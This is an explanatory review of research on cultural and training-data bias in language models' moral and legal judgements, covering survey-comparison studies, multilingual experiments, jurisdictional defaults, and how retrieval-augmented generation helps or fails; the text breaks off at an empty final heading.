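# Cultural and Training-Data Bias in Language Models' Ethical and Legal Judgements, and Whether Retrieval Reduces It

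## How a language model reaches a moral or legal judgement, and what counts as bias

A language model is culturally biased if it systematically favours one population's values or institutions when a question calls for another's or leaves the choice open. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People ask them whether to correct a colleague in public, whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and what they owe an ageing parent. The answers often come closest to the values of societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). These are the societies that researchers study most and that people write about most online. A legal answer can go wrong in a related way, by applying the law of a country where the user does not live. A common remedy is to give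 the model documents to work from, such as the relevant statute or an organisation's own code of ethics. Whether this helps depends on where the judgement came from and what is wrong with it.

### From training text to a default judgement

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes the text collection piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) to improve its prediction of the next token, a word or part of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a base model. A base model learns patterns from the text without anyone writing moral rules into it, such as which acts writers praise or condemn, and which agencies and statutes appear near a phrase like "income tax".

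Post-training then shapes how the model answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example questions paired with good answers. In later rounds, they reward the outputs that human or automated judges prefer. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in that order. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and its post-training at 45 billion, roughly 130 times less.

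Post-training can still determine which side a model takes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 value-laden questions at intervals during post-training. These questions call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, instead moved it 15 points towards supporting immigration. Later preference tuning usually changed the models' stances less, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data took nearly the same stances. The study did not measure the effect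 of pretraining, so it does not rule one out.

A default judgement is the moral or legal answer a model gives when the prompt names no culture, country or rulebook. The same model can answer very differently when the prompt names one. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on norms from 75 countries. All three models described a norm about gender roles as an outdated stereotype when the prompt named no country, but they accepted the norms they had rejected once the prompt included the country.

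### How retrieval changes the prompt

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its trained weights, without documents in the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, or "retrieval" for short) leaves the weights unchanged. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The corpus may be public, such as Wikipedia or a database of judgments. It may also be user-supplied, meaning that the user or the deploying organisation has chosen the documents, such as statutes, codes of ethics or internal policies. A typical system works in five steps.

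1. **Splitting.** Software cuts each document into passages. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives 100 to 1,000 tokens as the usual length.
2. **Turning passages into vectors.** A separate model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a list of *m* numbers, a vector **x**. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
3. **Ranking.** The embedding model converts the question into a vector **q** in the same way, and software scores every passage by its similarity to the question. One common score is the inner product, **q** · **x** = *q*₁*x*₁ + *q*₂*x*₂ + … + *q*ₘ*x*ₘ. Many systems then pass the top candidates to a reranker, a further model that compares each one with the question more closely and reorders them.
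4. **Inserting.** The best passages go into the prompt. In the set-up of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), these are the top five, under an instruction to answer the question based on the context that follows.
5. **Generating.** The model produces its answer from the whole prompt, and nothing in the procedure switches its parametric knowledge off.

Each step can fail, and some failures affect questions about country and culture. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. Splitting the text had separated the passage with the answer from the country's name. The passage referred only to "the country", and the search ranked it too low to retrieve. The same could happen with a statute, which may name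 its country only once, on the title page.

Near-duplicate legal documents make retrieval harder. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a standard system on 362 non-disclosure agreements that were nearly identical except for names and dates. More than 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong agreement. Adding a summary of about 150 characters to each passage to help identify its source reduced the error.

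A model may answer correctly even when the search misses the relevant provision, because it may know the provision from training. *StrucChunk* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that no model can do so. But such an answer relies on what the model learned in training, which the retrieved documents were meant to replace or check. Leung and colleagues found answers that drew on the model's own knowledge when the retrieved passages did not contain the information. In those cases, the model should have said that the information was missing.

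The choice of corpus also affects performance. In a test from *LRAGE* (2025), a tool for evaluating legal retrieval, a model predicted criminal charges in Chinese cases. Its score rose from 27.2 to 41.2 when it retrieved from a corpus of Chinese cases, and fell to 22.8 when it retrieved from Chinese Wikipedia.

### Misestimating what a population believes

Studies use "bias" for three different faults, and fixing one may not help with the others. The simplest to state is factual error about people. For example, if a model is asked how acceptable Algerians find a certain behaviour, the correct answer is whatever a good survey of Algerians would find. The people whose judgements serve as the comparison, here Algerians, are called the reference population.

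Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used such a survey, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating. To check whether the models got the size of the differences between societies right, they divided the standard deviation of each model's 90 estimates for a scenario by the standard deviation of the 90 survey averages. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variation, and the models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49. The researchers separately checked whether the models knew which societies are stricter and which more lenient, and the average correlation between the estimates and the survey was between 0.23 and 0.33. A model could in principle do well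 on one measure and badly on the other, but these models did poorly on both. The survey's weakness is that about 70% of respondents were students and the samples were not nationally representative, though student-only averages were almost identical to the full ones.

An average also hides disagreement within a society. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked people in five countries to choose between following a local custom and honouring someone's personal preference. Participants agreed with one another least when judging situations in their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice but not the spread of answers or people's uncertainty, where the best correlation was 0.24. A full account of what people in a society think therefore includes how far they differ. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that evaluations in general should also record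 distributions rather than single verdicts.

### Leaning towards one population in the model's own verdict

Describing a norm is different from endorsing it. A survey can check whether most people in a country expect a guest to finish the meal, but it cannot show that the verdict "you should finish the meal" is correct. If most respondents to a poll approved of paying women less for the same work, the poll would be good evidence of what they think but no evidence that the practice is fair.

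A study that calls a model's verdicts biased has to state what it compares them with. It can choose a reference population, in which case it measures only how close the verdicts are to that population's. Or it can argue for a standard, such as a professional code or a principle of equal treatment, and judge the verdicts against that. Without either, it can show that the verdicts lean one way, but not that they are biased. In experiments by Borah and colleagues, Llama and GPT models often let a personal preference override the custom, while Mistral nearly always followed the custom. The researchers counted neither choice as an error, because both can be reasonable.

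Eriksson and colleagues also found that models' default ratings resembled the models' own picture of Americans more than they resembled the Americans surveyed, so saying that a model "has American values" can mislead. They asked their four models to rate the same scenarios with no society named. In three of the four, these default ratings came closest to the ratings the model itself gave for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the defaults were compared with the real survey, the United States was only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

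The correct answer depends on the request. If a user asks for advice within a named tradition or code, a good answer applies it. If the user doesn't specify one and informed people disagree, a good answer sets out the disagreement, or gives a view and states the standard behind it.

### Applying the wrong country's law

Legal answers are easier to check than moral ones, because a reader can compare them with the law of a jurisdiction. If the law is unsettled, a correct answer states that it is. The error of interest here is assuming the wrong jurisdiction, which happens before the model interprets any statute. For example, an accurate answer about American unemployment insurance can be useless to someone in Germany. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, study underspecified prompts, which leave out a fact that the right answer depends on, in this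 case the country. A model's jurisdictional default is the country or region whose law it assumes when the prompt doesn't specify one.

If the user has named a country, the correct answer applies that country's law. If not, Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask, or open by stating which jurisdiction its answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information, uses a similar idea in its scoring. An answer fails if the jurisdiction is unknown and the response falls back on American institutions, dollar figures or laws without a caveat. The rule covers only American defaults, so an answer that assumed Chinese law without being asked to would pass.

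Wang and Suresh list four possible causes of their results: the make-up of the pretraining text, human feedback in post-training, the wording of translated prompts, and hidden instructions from the vendor. They cannot separate the effects of these causes with their audit.

### A manager asks about employees' messages

A hypothetical case illustrates all three faults. A manager asks a language model, "May the company read its employees' messages?" The manager doesn't say which country the company is in, whether the messages are on company accounts, or whether anyone has told the staff that their messages may be read.

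Suppose the company is in Romania. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee whom a private company had dismissed after monitoring his communications, and found a breach of his right to respect for private life. The Council of Europe's *Monitoring an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* explains that the national courts had failed to establish whether he had received prior notice, what specific reasons justified the monitoring, and whether the employer could have used less intrusive means. They had also disregarded the extent of the monitoring and the degree of intrusion. The judgment sets conditions on monitoring but does not forbid it, as the digital-rights network EDRi's *Human Rights Court sets limits on right to monitor employees* (2017) points out.

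If the company were in the United States, it would be subject to a federal law that makes it a crime to capture other people's communications without court approval or the consent of one party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. Congress has created a comparable scheme for email. But the rule on access to stored messages, reproduced in vLex's *Section 33 Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008), exempts conduct authorised by whoever provides the communications service. Mondaq's *US court affirms employers' right to read employees' email*, an older commentary, concludes that American employers may generally read messages on corporate accounts even without express consent. It cites *Fraser v. Nationwide*, in which a federal appeals court upheld an employer's reading of an employee's email.

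"Yes, the accounts belong to the company" is therefore roughly right for one manager and bad advice for the other. A model can also assume the right country but get the law wrong, for instance by telling the Romanian manager that European law bans all monitoring. If the prompt doesn't name a country, a useful reply would include questions about where the company operates, whose accounts are involved and what the staff already know.

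The model can also fail on the ethical question. If the manager asks how employees in a particular country would react to the monitoring, the model may give an estimate that is too close to its estimates for other countries. If the manager asks whether the monitoring is right, the model may present one view as common sense, perhaps that whoever pays for the system may read what is on it, or that private correspondence is off limits whatever the reason. To call either view biased, a critic needs a reference population or an argued standard, such as the principle that monitoring must be necessary and disclosed. A model that concludes the monitoring is fine because it is lawful has not addressed whether it is right.

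Documents could fix some of these problems. If the model defaults to the wrong country's law, the text of the right country's statute or leading judgment would correct that, provided someone knows which country is the right one. A passage from the American statute does not show that the company is American. The company's staff policy would help establish whether employees had notice, and a code of ethics would supply the standard that the question does not state.

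Suppose the policy reserves a right to read every message at any time. A model that treats the policy as decisive will answer that the monitoring is legal. In *Bărbulescu*, the employee had broken company rules by using a work computer privately, but he still had a right to privacy. The National Law Review quotes the Court as saying that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". The policy helps show whether employees were told about the monitoring, but it doesn't settle whether the monitoring is legal.

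A code of ethics has a similar limit. If staff at a headquarters in one country wrote it, a model that applies it faithfully to an office elsewhere will also apply their assumptions. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a study of how models use cultural norms, notes that access to cultural knowledge does not determine which norms apply to a given situation. Someone still has to decide whether the manager's question should be answered by the headquarters' code, the expectations of the local staff, or a standard that could overrule both.

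## Comparisons of model answers with surveys of human moral values

A common way to look for cultural bias is to give a model survey questions and compare its answers with those of people in many countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave models standardised questionnaires. Nine of them use the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's values and beliefs around the world since 1981.

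The prompt determines what such a comparison measures. A question that names no country measures the model's default judgement, while a question about the average Nigerian tests the model's knowledge of Nigerians' views. Some researchers instead use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as someone from Nigeria. A poor result may then mean that the model lacks this knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it well when answering in the persona.

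### Estimates for 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its questionnaire comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework, and covers six values:

- **Care:** compassion for people who suffer.
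- **Equality:** equal shares for everyone.
- **Proportionality:** rewards that match merit.
- **Loyalty:** solidarity with one's group.
- **Authority:** deference to traditions and leaders.
- **Purity:** sanctity and the avoidance of degradation.

Respondents rated statements about each value from 1 to 5. Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would respond to the same statements. They asked each question ten times, collecting 103,680 answers, and ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. Repeating the questions smooths out random variation in a model's answers, but the comparison for any one model still rests on 288 averages, one for each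 of six values in 48 countries.

The models overestimated people's overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that the models tended to overestimate Care and Authority in Western nations and to underestimate Equality and Purity in most nations, particularly the less Westernised ones.

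A map in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that GPT-4o estimated overall moral concern more accurately for Western nations. The total error was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. A model can overestimate Canadians' moral concern and still be more accurate about them than about Moroccans, if its error for Canada is smaller. GPT-4o portrayed Moroccans as less concerned about morality than they report being.

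The researchers checked whether using English had produced the gap. They surveyed 4,666 more people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, so English wording alone cannot explain the gap.

The questionnaire could have caused these deviations if its six values suit some societies better than others. The team therefore ran another test with Morality-as-Cooperation, a framework that describes morality as seven strategies for cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. The models' estimates for non-Western populations again deviated widely from the survey data, which came from 63 countries in 29 languages.

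The main sample came from the internet, so its members may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for that, so the true errors could be larger or smaller than reported. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* that people in different countries may also use rating scales differently, and that some may avoid the extremes. If Nigerians choose 5 more readily than Canadians do, part of the gap between their scores reflects how they fill in questionnaires. A model that doesn't account for this habit will predict the survey answers badly but may still be right about how much Nigerians care.

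The comparison also doesn't show that models do worse than people would. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that liberals and conservatives misread each other's values in predictable ways. An American guessing at Moroccan answers might do as badly as GPT-4o.

The study also doesn't establish a cause, though Atari suspects the training data and the later tuning of chatbots. Atari notes that models may be more accurate about countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. But those countries are also rich and Western, so the correlation doesn't show that press freedom is the reason.

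### How to read a distance

Zewail and colleagues combined the errors for each country into a single number, the Euclidean distance. If *h* is the average human rating for a value and *m* is the model's estimate, the distance over the six values is

*d* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²].

Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it gives large errors more weight. A made-up case shows the effect. Suppose a model's estimates for a country differ from the survey by these amounts, where a minus sign means that the estimate is too low:

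| Value | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Equality | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Proportionality | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Loyalty | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Authority | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Purity | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The squares add up to 0.99, and the square root of 0.99 is about 1.0. Purity alone supplies almost two-thirds of the sum.

The distance would still be 1.0 if every sign were reversed, even though the model would then overrate Purity by 0.8 and Equality by 0.5 instead of underrating them. A model that rated all six values 0.4 too high would also have a distance of about 1.0. The distance shows where the estimates are worst, but readers need the signed gaps to tell whether a model overestimates or underestimates a population's moral concern. Averaging the signed gaps can hide the size of the errors, since the average in this example is only −0.12 because the high and low estimates partly cancel.

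### Two findings on larger models

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that larger models and instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions) often reflect people's moral attitudes better. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) concludes that models understate the differences between cultures and that increasing model size doesn't reliably help.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared models' answers with the World Values Survey's ratings of 19 behaviours in 55 countries and a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of eight moral topics in 39 countries. For open models, they measured the probabilities of paired sentences, such as "In the United States, divorce is ethical" and the same sentence with "unethical". They subtracted the log probability of the second sentence from that of the first, averaged the result over five pairs of moral terms, and rescaled it to run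 from −1 to +1. They could not get these probabilities through OpenAI's interface, so they asked OpenAI's chat models directly for a number in the same range.

They then calculated Pearson's correlation, *r*, between the model's scores and the survey's. An *r* of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls perfectly as the other rises. The table gives some of their results. The number of parameters, or weights, measures a model's size.

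| Model | Parameters | Source of the score | *r*, World Values Survey | *r*, Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 117 million | Probabilities | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Gemma | 9 billion | Probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Falcon | 40 billion | Probabilities | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | Probabilities | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | Probabilities | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Not given | Direct question | 0.50 | 0.62 |

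These figures give little support to the claim about size. The smallest GPT-2 did better than two Llama models some 600 times larger. Instruction tuning wasn't enough for a high correlation either, because the Llama 3.3 model had it and still scored close to zero. The three OpenAI chat models had the highest correlations on the World Values Survey, but the researchers asked only these models for a number, and some of their lead may come from this easier form of the question. Gemma and Falcon did well without being asked for a number.

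Mohammadi and colleagues add that a model may match opinion in Western nations but deviate markedly where its training text represents the culture poorly. Their results for individual countries only partly fit this pattern. On the Pew questions, no model did well in every country, and Falcon agreed strongly with respondents in parts of the Middle East.

Münker tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama (United States), Mistral (Europe) and Qwen (China) families. Each model answered the 36 statements of the Moral Foundations questionnaire 50 times for each of 19 populations, with a short persona prompt naming the population. The larger Mistral model came much closer to the human answers than the smaller one, with an average difference of 1.04 against 3.49. The larger model did worse in the other two families, with average differences of 2.01 against 1.64 for Llama and 1.14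 against 0.82 for Qwen.

These differences are hard to interpret. Münker calls the measure a "mean absolute difference" without defining it, and it reaches 4.79 for the small Mistral model and Egypt. Two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot differ by more than 4, so the figures cannot be ordinary average gaps and can be used at most to rank the models.

The evidence of flattening also varies by model. Münker tested whether a model's answers to each statement differed between populations by more than chance. The small Mistral model's answers differed on only 2 of the 36 statements, the small Llama model's on 21, and the small Qwen model's on 34. The larger Mistral and Qwen models' answers differed on nearly as many as the small Qwen model's. However, a model that gives almost identical answers each time can pass this test even if its answers differ between countries far less than people's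 do.

Münker's figures don't fit the regional pattern that Zewail and colleagues found. Münker writes that the models represent Western perspectives better, but the average difference across the six models was about 1.4 for the five African populations and 1.6 for the five European ones. The difference was largest for Japan, at 2.97. Because the measure is undefined, this is weak evidence against the 48-country study, but it is a reason not to assume that every model errs most on African populations.

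### Metric, prompt or model?

Most of the apparent conflict between Münker's results and those of Mohammadi and colleagues comes from the metric. Mohammadi and colleagues correlated scores across countries and topics together, and a model can score well on this by reproducing which acts people condemn almost everywhere. Suppose people in country A rate stealing at −0.9 and divorce at 0.4, while people in country B rate them at −0.9 and −0.2. A model that gives both countries −0.8 for stealing and 0.1 for divorce captures no difference between them, but its scores still have a correlation of 0.92 with the survey. The correlations for single countries have the same weakness, because they compare topics within a country.

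*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), from the Utrecht team that reported the correlations, measures the spread between countries directly and finds the flattening that Münker describes. The variance of the moral ratings was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but between 0.004 and 0.021 in five small models. Even the best of the five, a Qwen model, therefore reproduced only about half of the survey's spread, measured as a standard deviation. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar shortfall using everyday norms and a different method.

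The results also depend on which models were tested. OpenAI's models produced the strongest results in the correlation study, but Münker did not include them. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters did badly in both studies, with correlations near zero in the correlation study and the second-largest difference from human answers in Münker's. All of these models now have successors, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

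The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate, because no one ran both studies' prompts on the same models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that a change as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' choices.

How the software chooses each word of an answer can matter just as much. Libovický put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the average squared difference between their answers and national averages. By this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069. A Mistral model that gave its reasoning before each answer was 0.022 from the Americans when the software drew each word at random from the likely ones, and 0.188 from them when it always took the most likely word. The same model therefore looked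 either about as close to Americans as another Western population, or further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

### National averages as a standard

All these comparisons, apart from some of Libovický's, treat a country's average answer as the correct one. If half of a population rates an act 1 and the other half rates it 5, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but agrees with no one. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites World Values Survey data in which values within a country vary with age cohort and social position. A model could therefore match a national average while misjudging both younger and older people.

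Averages also leave out the connections between answers. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated how strongly each pair of answers is correlated, in people and in repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two patterns. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The Mistral set-up that came closest to Americans' average answers was 1.62 away from their pattern, because its answers were too rigidly linked to resemble those of any real group of respondents.

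The survey averages can be wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues recorded "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a 1-to-10 scale and included them in the averages. If nine out of ten people give an average rating of 5 and the tenth doesn't answer, the country's score drops to 4.5. Countries where many people decline to answer therefore look stricter than they are. The surveys can also be out of date. The Pew data are from 2013, so a model that correctly described a later change in attitudes would score lower.

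### Verdicts on who should receive a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared models' own verdicts with people's. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scenarios that earlier studies had put to people. In each scenario, two patients need the only available kidney, and the model chooses between them. Fetzer (2026) notes that the people in the earlier studies had no specified medical training, so the comparison is with lay opinion rather than transplant practice.

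The first experiment described patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They disagreed more about dependants; Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preferred patients with fewer.

A second experiment tested how models weigh one consideration against another. It combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no major problems and skin cancer in remission), giving eight patients and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared the models' choices between patients with those of 289 people. People and models agreed on the top two patients and the bottom two. Among the middle four, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse.

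Some models decided every case by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured the younger patient, but might choose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health problem.

The models differed most from people in cases where people disagreed with each other. When one patient was better placed on every attribute, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. In contested cases, most models often preferred the patient whom the majority of people rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting.

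Models also varied less in their choices. Across the 14 scenarios of the first experiment, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models with reported figures, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the human figure comes from many people and each model's figure from 60 runs of one system. A single person who answered the same questions 60 times might also be consistent. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that organisations often use one model repeatedly. If many hospitals consulted the same model about a choice that divides the public, they would get the same answer almost every time.

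When given the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing, people used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but models rarely chose it. Rewording the option, for instance as a request for more information, had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

The study tests whether a model's confidence matches the level of agreement among people. It doesn't compare countries, so it cannot show that the models lean towards any one culture. Dickerson and colleagues also say that such cases often have no single correct answer.

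The researchers then tried to correct the mismatch by fine-tuning four smaller open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further decisions from each person. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters did best, improving from 58% to 77% accuracy. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. When the coin flip was available, the fine-tuned models began to use it, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

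## Experiments that vary the language or the training data

Survey comparisons can show that a model misjudges some populations more than others, but they don't show why. The usual explanation is the training data. It combines four claims, and each would need its own experiment:

- Some societies supply far more of the training text than others. A test would train the same model on different mixes of text and compare the verdicts.
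- The text frames moral topics in particular ways, for instance by mentioning a country mostly in reports of violence. A test would keep the amount of text fixed and change the framing.
- Much of the text about some societies comes from outsiders. A test would replace their descriptions with insiders' own.
- The people who rate answers during post-training come from a narrow group. A test would train the same model on feedback from raters in different countries.

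Researchers have mostly run easier experiments. They change the language of the question, compare models before and after post-training, or fine-tune a finished model on survey answers.

### Why a verdict can change with the language

If a model absorbs moral views from its training text, a question in Urdu might elicit views that are common in Urdu writing. For example, when asked whether a man may skip the queue at a pharmacy to collect medicine for his sick mother, a model might answer yes in English and no in Urdu because it applies a stricter standard for queueing in Urdu. But the answer could also change for other reasons. The Urdu verb may suggest pushing people aside, in which case the two questions describe different acts. The model may process Urdu poorly and miss the mother's illness. The difference could also be random, since a model may answer the same question differently even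 in one language.

Researchers can check for most of this. Translating the Urdu version back into English and asking again would reveal a change in wording. A factual question about the story, such as why the man is in a hurry, would test comprehension. Repeating the question would measure random variation. If the difference remains after these checks, the next question is whether Urdu speakers would also say no.

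Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated two English collections of moral scenarios into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. The collections were MoralExceptQA, with 148 cases of rule-breaking, and ETHICS, with more than 130,000 scenarios. Seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the actions were acceptable. The models generally scored best in English, and many did badly in Hindi and Urdu. Verdicts in these two languages also differed from those on the same scenarios in the other languages.

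The scores are weak evidence about the models' values because the researchers had no answers from speakers of the other languages and used the English datasets' labels instead. A model that reproduced Urdu speakers' views perfectly would lose marks wherever those views differ from the English labels. Limited ability in the language also affected the results. Models refused or broke the required format more often in Hindi and Urdu, and the scores exclude those answers. The researchers found that the translations preserved meaning, so wording is probably not the main cause of the score differences between languages, but that check can't show whether they come from the models' language ability or their values.

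The models' explanations also changed with the language. A Llama model classified them, and appeals to duty and divine command were more common in Hindi and Urdu, while appeals to consequences and social agreements were more common in English. A cultural explanation would fit this pattern but not another of the study's results. Purity influenced verdicts more in English than in Hindi or Urdu, which is not what Farid and colleagues expected from the populations concerned.

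In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave two OpenAI models, a Llama model and a Mistral model a 36-item questionnaire on the six values of the 48-country study. Each model answered it 100 times in each of eight languages, which Aksoy grouped as WEIRD (English, French, Spanish and Russian) or non-WEIRD (Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese). Every model scored higher on Care in the WEIRD languages; the Mistral model, for example, averaged 3.97 against 3.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. On Equality, the OpenAI models scored higher in the non-WEIRD languages, while the other two scored lower.

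Aksoy concludes that models do not impose English moral norms on every other language. The variation in scores across languages rules out a single fixed set of scores, but it doesn't show that the scores reflect what speakers of each language think. When Aksoy compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages, no model fully matched the people, and the gaps were larger and less stable in Arabic and Japanese than in English. The instructions may also have affected the scores, because the models were told to avoid negative sentences, yet the lowest option on the scale was "does not describe me at all". If that rule had a stronger effect in one language than in another, the scores would differ for reasons unrelated to values.

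### Whether answers match a language's speakers

Danish and Dutch are useful test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used them to try to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training on a model's values. They reasoned that if a model's values come from its pretraining text, its answers in Danish should resemble Danes' views. If its values come from post-training, which is mostly in English, the answers should lean towards American views.

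The researchers tested three Google Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, without naming a country. They compared the share of imagined respondents who were in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. All six leaned towards American values in English, where the comparison was with other English-speaking countries.

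Neither prediction holds across the languages. The reasoning also depends on a model drawing mainly on Danish text when it answers in Danish. If it draws on English text from pretraining instead, its answers could lean towards American views without any influence from post-training.

Random variation makes the results even harder to interpret. Rystrøm and colleagues repeated their questions and found that the models' stances were less stable than those of resampled survey respondents. A model's consistency was a better predictor of its match with a population than its ability in the language. The best match was a correlation of only about 0.4. Most correlations between the countries' own values are between 0.7 and 0.95, so the models' answers are too imprecise to show whether a model leans Danish or American.

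Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered far more countries with a single model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it survey questions about acts such as tax cheating and abortion, using the languages each country's respondents had used. The model's answers varied between languages, but they matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD countries and the rest differed less in the model's answers than in the surveys. Some of the mismatch comes from the study's design, because two countries that ran the survey only in Spanish receive the same model score, however much their respondents' answers differ.

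The studies so far use fixed questions with a limited choice of answers. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people and models to write the moral of a story in their own words. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and used software to translate each summary into all 14 languages. Three readers per story and language each wrote a moral, giving 588. Seven models wrote morals for the same summaries and were told to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country. Wu and Piper then used embedding models to measure how similar the morals were in meaning.

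They found no significant sign that translation had distorted the morals people gave for the stories. Nearly all the models gave morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Two smaller models varied more than people did, but their morals also resembled people's less, so the variation probably reflects poor answers.

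Culture accounts for little of the human variation that the models lacked. Morals written by two people in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, a difference just short of statistical significance. Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals. A model that writes much the same moral every time would look too uniform across languages even if culture had no effect.

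Culture did have some effect in a follow-up survey, where readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own region to those written by people from elsewhere. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. Readers' approval is therefore poor evidence that a model has captured local views.

### Looking for the cause in the training text

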